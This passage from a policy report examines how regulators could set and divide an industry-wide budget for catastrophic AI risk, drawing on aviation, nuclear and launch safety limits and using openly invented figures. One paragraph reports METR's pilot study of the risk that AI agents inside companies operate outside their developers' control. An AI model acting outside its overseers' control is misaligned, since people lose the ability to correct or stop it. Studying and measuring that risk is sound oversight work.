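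| SB 53, release reports | One new or substantially modified model | At deployment | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A summary of the developer's assessment |
| SB 53 and RAISE, periodic summaries | One developer's internal models | Every three months or on another schedule | Catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary sent to state officials |
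| EU Code of Practice | Usually one model | The model's lifecycle, with regular updates | Four named risks and any others identified | Acceptable or not, for each risk and overall |
| White House accord | Each signatory's internal controls | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No announced list for a risk verdict | No risk verdict |

### Who is responsible for the total?

None of these instruments makes anyone responsible for keeping the industry-wide risk below a limit. The EU comes closest in practice, because the AI Office receives reports from several major developers, and an expert panel can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But those powers apply to particular models, and the Code sets no limit on their combined risk.

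Anthropic argues that outside bodies should decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their safety arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards. Such a system would hold every developer to the same test, but it would not add up their risks. Ten developers could each make an acceptable argument while the total risk kept rising with the number of models in use.

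METR, an organization outside government, made a first attempt at a joint assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate without their developers' control. The study covered only that kind of risk, from February 16 to March 16, and METR cannot require the companies to reduce it.

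## How could one limit cover both single models and the total?

A regulator responsible for total risk could set a risk budget, an overall limit that it divides among developers and then among their models. Each model would still have its own limit, but the limits would add up to the total the regulator chose. Aviation regulators once divided an accident rate this way, and nuclear and space regulators have faced related choices about what to count. None of the limits they chose caps the total for a year, so a yearly budget for AI would go further.

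### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, such as a complete loss of control. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British regulators derived the number from their work on the supersonic Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that the design of the airplane's systems caused 10% of them. That left 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all accidents caused by system design together.

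To prove that a design met this total, engineers would have had to analyze every hazard together. The regulators considered that somewhat impractical, so they instead assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a limit of 1 in a billion, an equal share of the total.

The shares keep the total within its limit only if that assumption holds. An airplane with 200 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of 2 in 10 million, twice the intended total. The FAA now says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because airplanes designed under them have proved acceptably safe, with the help of rules that don't depend on probabilities. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Manufacturers should also check whether a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error could disable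 several supposedly independent parts at once.

An AI regulator could copy the arithmetic but would have no comparable safety record to check it against. It would also struggle to count the failure conditions, because Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Adding up risk across a fleet

Under a limit per flight-hour, the expected number of accidents grows with the hours flown. When the FAA finds a defect in airplanes already in service, it therefore calculates two figures. One is the risk of death per flight-hour for a person on board. The other is how many deaths to expect across all the affected airplanes over the rest of their service lives if nobody requires a repair.

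The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives guidelines of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour and, for airplanes carrying at least 150 people, 3 expected deaths. The agency published this version as a draft for comment in early 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts.

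Suppose a defect causes one fatal crash per billion flight-hours, and each crash kills 150 people. The risk per flight-hour is a hundredth of the FAA's guideline for that measure. But if 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 more years, they will fly 60 million hours in total, and the FAA should expect 0.06 crashes and 9 deaths, three times its guideline for total deaths. A small fleet can meet the guideline for total deaths but exceed the one for risk per flight-hour. Ten airplanes flying the same hours per year, with one year left and a crash rate of 5 per 10 million flight-hours, would have 2.25 expected deaths, but a risk per flight-hour five times the guideline.

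The FAA describes these figures as guidelines that neither limit nor compel action, and it applies them to one defect at a time. If a defect affects several groups of airplanes, the FAA usually adds up their expected deaths but uses the highest risk per flight-hour of any group. An AI regulator could similarly add up accident risks across models and also limit the risk from the most dangerous one.

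### Why nuclear regulators began to look at whole sites

Nuclear regulators count risk by the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core to no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If three reactors at one site each just met that goal and failed independently, the chance of core damage at the site would be about 3 in 10,000 a year. The NRC intended its safety goals to guide general rules, not to decide individual licenses.

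In the early 1980s, the NRC proposed numerical guidelines for public risk that would have applied to whole sites. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, some commenters objected that reactors sharing a site would face stricter requirements than reactors standing alone. To avoid disadvantaging shared sites, the NRC switched to limits per reactor, and so its rules gave nobody a reason to estimate a site's total risk. A limit on each AI developer's total risk would invite the same objection, because a company with nine models would need a lower average risk per model than a company with one.

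In 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Simultaneous accidents can strain shared equipment and emergency resources, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments*. Regulators began to ask whether assessing one reactor at a time was enough. *IAEA Project* (Coman and Poghosyan, 2018) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's first project on the subject, which ran from 2012 to 2015.

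The change is still incomplete. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an IAEA official told an NRC conference that the field still had a "one reactor at the time mindset", although nearly 80% of sites worldwide have several reactors. An NRC researcher at the same session said that just adding the risks of two reactors had provided no new insights, and that her team instead studied how the reactors could affect each other. It found that accidents damaging more than one reactor were always less frequent than single-reactor accidents, by a factor that depended on how strongly the reactors were linked. Links can also help, as when one reactor's crew can borrow a working pump from another.

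Simple addition does work for expected harm, even when failures share a cause. The NRC uses this reasoning to estimate a site's risk from shared causes by multiplying the risk per reactor by the number of reactors. It considers this estimate cautious because a double accident appears to cause less than twice the health effects of a single one.

An AI regulator would have to decide whether its budget should limit expected harm or the probability of at least one catastrophe. Expected harm is easier to divide among models that share a flaw, but it doesn't distinguish a rare, enormous loss from a smaller, more likely one.

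An older US rule on reactor sites accounts for links between reactors without calculating their total risk. If an accident at one reactor wouldn't set off an accident at another, the operator can plan the safety zones around each reactor separately. If the reactors are interconnected, the operator must assume that all of them release radioactive material at the same time. An AI regulator could likewise let developers assess unrelated models separately but require a joint assessment of models that share training or safeguards.

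### What the launch limit covers

Spaceflight regulators limit expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would seriously injure or kill if the operator could repeat it many times. As described earlier, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The US Air Force made a similar change in 2010, having concluded after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit that it could allow more risk without harming public safety.

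A combined limit lets operators offset a high risk in one category with low risks in the others. A launch with risks of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old debris limit, but it passes the new one. The old limits allowed a total of at most 90 in a million without a waiver. The FAA expresses the new limit with only one significant digit, so a total of up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. Rounding is reasonable when estimates are uncertain, but here it raised the effective limit to almost 50% above the stated one.

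The limit applies to each launch, from lift-off until the vehicle reaches orbit. A hundred launches with 0.0001 expected casualties each (100 in a million) would all pass, though their combined total would be 0.01. According to *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, analysts sometimes state space risks per year but more commonly per mission.

The FAA gives a return from orbit its own risk budget because launch and reentry are separate events. A suborbital flight has a single budget from lift-off to landing because a vehicle that doesn't reach orbit must come down within minutes. This distinction matches the earlier conclusion about time horizons for AI. A closed model can have a separate budget for each year, while published weights, like a suborbital flight, need a single budget for all later risk.

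Separate budgets can leave gaps. The consulting firm ACTA pointed out that neither the launch budget nor the reentry budget covers a vehicle that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed but said it had legal authority only over deliberate reentries. A budget that covered only the models a developer chose to deploy would similarly miss a stolen model.

### An invented budget for AI

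Campos and colleagues describe a developer's risk tolerance as a budget, but no published AI proposal appears to divide up a numerical limit for the whole industry. The industry budget and the schemes for sharing it below were therefore constructed for this report, except for proposals credited to named authors.

Suppose a regulator limits the industry's risk of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year, or 10 in 10,000. It divides this risk equally among the five invented developers from earlier, so each gets 2 in 10,000. Each developer makes six releases a year, so each release may carry a risk of 0.33 in 10,000 over its 18 months in service. This equals 0.22 in 10,000 a year for each of the nine models a developer has in service at once.

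| Industry | Share per developer, in 10,000 a year | Share per release, in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, six releases each | 2 | 0.33 |
| Six developers, six releases each | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| Five developers, one of which makes a seventh release | 2 | 0.29 for that developer, 0.33 for the others |

In the earlier example, each release had a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, and the industry's total was 15 in 10,000 a year. All five developers would therefore exceed their shares. Each could comply by cutting the risk of each release by a third or by releasing four models a year instead of six.

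A sixth developer would reduce each existing developer's share by a sixth. An extra release would affect only the developer that made it, because the regulator divides the budget among developers first. If the regulator divided it directly among releases, a developer could take a larger share by splitting its work into smaller steps. A developer that made twelve small releases instead of six would have 12 of the industry's 36 releases and a third of the budget, or 3.33 in 10,000, and the other four developers would get 1.67 in 10,000 each.

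The division works best when risks add up, as they roughly do for accidents. It can be much too strict for misuse. Suppose all five developers have models that attackers can use interchangeably, and the misuse risk is 5 in 10,000 for each model alone and for all of them together. The industry is then well within its budget of 10 in 10,000, but every developer exceeds its share of 2. A regulator could count this risk once for the whole industry and require the same safeguards from every developer. If models were dangerous mainly in combination, the shares would be too lenient, and the regulator would need to set aside part of the budget for combinations.

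### Are the estimates too uncertain to add?

Adding up risk estimates for separate models doesn't make the relative error worse, even when the estimates are as uncertain as the biological risk forecasts discussed earlier, which varied 200-fold within the middle half of the answers. If every developer's estimate is too low by a factor of three, the total is too low by the same factor. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the total of five equal estimates with a standard error of 50% each has a standard error of about 22%.

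Dividing the budget is harder to defend, because nobody can tell whether a model's risk is 0.33 or 0.5 in 10,000, yet in the hypothetical industry only the lower figure would pass. Uncertainty is therefore a better argument against precise limits for single releases than against estimating the total.

Other industries have not fully solved this problem either. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance at the time did not explain how officials should account for uncertainty in their decisions. Speakers at the nuclear conference worried about extrapolating beyond the data to multi-reactor accidents, because the industry's incident database had only 100 events.

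Caution in each estimate can also distort the total. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), which covers US military test ranges, recommends methods that tend to overestimate risk. This is sensible when checking one mission, but if five developers each double their best estimate to be safe, the total doubles too. But the FAA asks for best estimates in its fleet calculations, and checks them by testing whether the same assumptions predict past events. AI assessors can't do this for catastrophes, but they could test their methods on smaller incidents.

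Koessler and colleagues point out that any risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators could check the figures, or that a company could ask a different assessor to estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor judges the whole risk. These measures would help against deliberate bias but not against a mistaken assumption shared by all the assessors.

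### Who should get the largest share?

Equal shares are simple, but they give a company with one little-used model as much of the budget as a company with a billion users. The regulator could divide the budget by usage instead. If one developer had half of all use and the other four had an eighth each, the first would get 5 in 10,000 and each of the others 1.25 in 10,000. This makes sense for accidents, which become more likely with use, but less sense for misuse, since a single user can carry out an attack. The regulator also couldn't reliably measure how much open-weight models are used.

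Dividing the budget by usage would protect established companies, because a new developer has no users and would get no budget. The regulator could set aside 1 in 10,000 for newcomers, which would leave each of the five existing developers 1.8 in 10,000 under equal shares. Even then, a sixth developer would start with little more than half of what each competitor had, and a seventh might get nothing. If the regulator raised the total budget for each newcomer, competition would be fairer, but the budget would no longer limit total risk.

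Tradable shares would let a developer that could reduce risk cheaply sell part of its risk budget to one that couldn't. If two developers each had a share of 2 in 10,000 but posed a risk of 3 in 10,000, one could reduce its risk to 1 in 10,000 and sell the unused 1 in 10,000 to the other, which could then stay at 3. Their combined risk would be 4 in 10,000, the sum of their original shares. A new developer could also enter the market by buying shares, although rich companies might buy them up to keep competitors out.

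Similar markets exist for pollution, which regulators can measure, but they can only estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Trading would strengthen the incentive to underestimate risk, because a developer with a low estimate could sell the part of its share that it appeared not to need. For now, this seems a strong enough reason to reject tradable shares for catastrophic risk from AI.

### Developers and models beyond the regulator's reach

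A national regulator may have no authority over some of the companies that contribute to the total. Suppose the limit on total risk is 10 in 10,000, and the regulator has authority over three of the five developers. If the two foreign developers each contribute 3 in 10,000, that leaves 4 in 10,000 for the domestic developers, or 1.33 each. If the foreign developers' combined risk rose to 10 in 10,000, nothing would be left for the domestic developers, and even closing all three would leave the country with a risk equal to the limit.

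A fixed domestic budget of 6 in 10,000 would avoid this result. The regulator could publish its estimate of the foreign risk separately, so that the public would see the total and the government would know how much it had to gain from an international agreement.

Aviation has a partial solution. The country where an airplane was designed is responsible for its continued safety worldwide, but the FAA can also act on its own against a foreign design. An AI regulator could similarly keep a foreign company from selling its model locally, but it could not stop someone abroad from using that model to attack targets in the regulator's country.

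For open-weight models, the regulator could count the estimated risk over all future years against the developer's budget in the year of release. In the earlier example, a model whose hazard rate halved every year had a total future risk of about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of a developer's annual share. Counting the risk year by year would make it easier to update, but it would keep using up the developer's budget after the developer could no longer reduce the risk, and if the company closed, there would be no budget to count the risk against. Neither method covers weights that a foreign developer publishes or that developers published before the budget existed.

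### Replacing and retiring models

A strict budget could prevent a developer from making its products safer. Suppose a developer has used its whole share of 2 in 10,000 a year and wants to replace a model that carries a risk of 0.4 in 10,000 with one that carries 0.2. Customers need two months to switch, so both models would run during that time and the developer's total would rise to 2.2. If the regulator refused, the total would stay at 2 instead of eventually falling to 1.8. The overlap would add about 0.03 in 10,000 to the risk, and the safer model would make up for that within two months of the old one's retirement.

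The regulator could allow the overlap if the developer committed to a retirement date. The FAA handles airplane defects in a similar way. It can let a fleet keep flying until repairs are made, and it calculates how long they can take before the expected deaths reach a guideline, usually 3. At 0.01 expected deaths a day, that would be 300 days. The FAA treats the guideline as a maximum and still wants the repair as soon as reasonably practical. It also advises against any commercial passenger flights, however short the repair period, when the risk to a person on board exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour.

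Other exceptions could follow the Range Commanders Council's approach to waivers. A range commander who accepts a risk above the usual criteria must understand the extra risk and the benefits, and must record the decision in a formal waiver, preferably before the mission. An AI regulator could publish similar waivers and count the extra risk in the industry total.

If the regulator counts models in service each year, it needs no adjustment for retirement because a retired model drops out of the next year's total. If it counts a model's whole lifetime risk at release, it could subtract part of that risk when the developer retires the model early. For example, if it had counted 0.5 in 10,000 for 18 months of service and the developer retired the model after 12, it might subtract a third, or about 0.17 in 10,000. But this would subtract too much if an attacker had already got the help they needed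 from the model. The regulator should subtract nothing for published weights, since copies remain in use.

Retirement credits are easy to abuse if they depend on old estimates. Suppose a model had a catastrophic risk of 0.4 in 10,000 a year at launch but now has a risk of 0.1 because most of its users have left. If the developer received a credit of 0.4 for retiring it, it could release a new model with a risk of 0.4. The developer's reported total would stay the same while the real risk rose by 0.3. A credit should therefore equal the model's present risk, minus any risk that moves with its remaining users to the developer's other models.

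That rule would give a developer about to retire a model a reason to overstate its current risk. To prevent this, the regulator could base the credit on the lower of the new estimate and the last one published before the developer announced the retirement. It should also refuse credit for a model that the developer has stopped selling but still uses internally for risky work.

### How high should the total be, and what about benefits?

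The invented limit of 1 in 1,000 a year is arbitrary and would be very lenient by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The comparison is loose because some of those limits cover one kind of installation, not a whole industry.

When a budget adds up the risks of many models, the benefits should be counted over the same models. Developers could fairly object to comparing the combined risk of nine models with the benefits of only the newest one. Suppose the nine models are together worth $9 billion a year to their users, but withdrawing any one would cost users only $200 million because most would switch to another. A regulator setting the limit on total risk should consider the $9 billion. When it decides whether to withdraw one model,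 it should compare the $200 million with the resulting fall in total risk.

To put such comparisons on a common scale, maritime regulators used aviation revenue to estimate how much benefit society requires for each death it tolerates, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances. A regulator could still allow a higher total if the benefits were large, but it would have to make that judgment openly instead of deriving it from revenue.

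### Limiting growth or only reporting

A cap on the rate of increase would avoid having to divide a total. It would also rely on comparisons between models, which are easier to make than estimates of absolute risk. But a permitted rise of 1 in 10,000 each year still adds 10 in 10,000 over ten years.

A percentage cap would be worse. At 10% a year, the invented industry's total could rise from 15 to 39 in 10,000 over the same period. If the cap applied to each company separately, it would also let the most dangerous developer add the most risk. A developer at 4 in 10,000 could add 0.4 in the first year, while a careful competitor at 0.5 could add only 0.05. A rate cap is more useful for reaching a total limit gradually. If the regulator required the industry's risk to fall by 1 in 10,000 each year, the total would go from 15 to 10 over five years instead of being cut by a third at once.

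The least demanding option is to require risk reports in several units without setting a binding limit on the total. Each developer would estimate the risk from each release, from each model over its lifetime, and from all its models over the coming year. The regulator would combine the yearly estimates into a range for the industry and explain how much it thought they overlapped. No company would have to withdraw a model over a small, uncertain difference in estimated risk, so companies would also have less incentive to underestimate it. The drawback is that the published total could keep rising.

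As a middle course, a regulator could attach duties to the total without making it an automatic limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. A developer that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outside evaluators, and the regulator could have the power to veto the activity. The proposal concerns decisions by individual companies, but a regulator could apply the same idea to an industry total.

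The limit could also use two thresholds, as British nuclear regulators do. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is a common rule in British safety law.

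For the invented industry, the regulator might set an upper threshold of 10 in 10,000 and a lower one of 1 in 10,000. With the total at 15 in 10,000, the regulator would have to review every developer's models and explain publicly which ones it would restrict or why it would restrict none. Once the total fell below 10, developers would still have to make affordable improvements, so they could not simply use up the rest of the budget.
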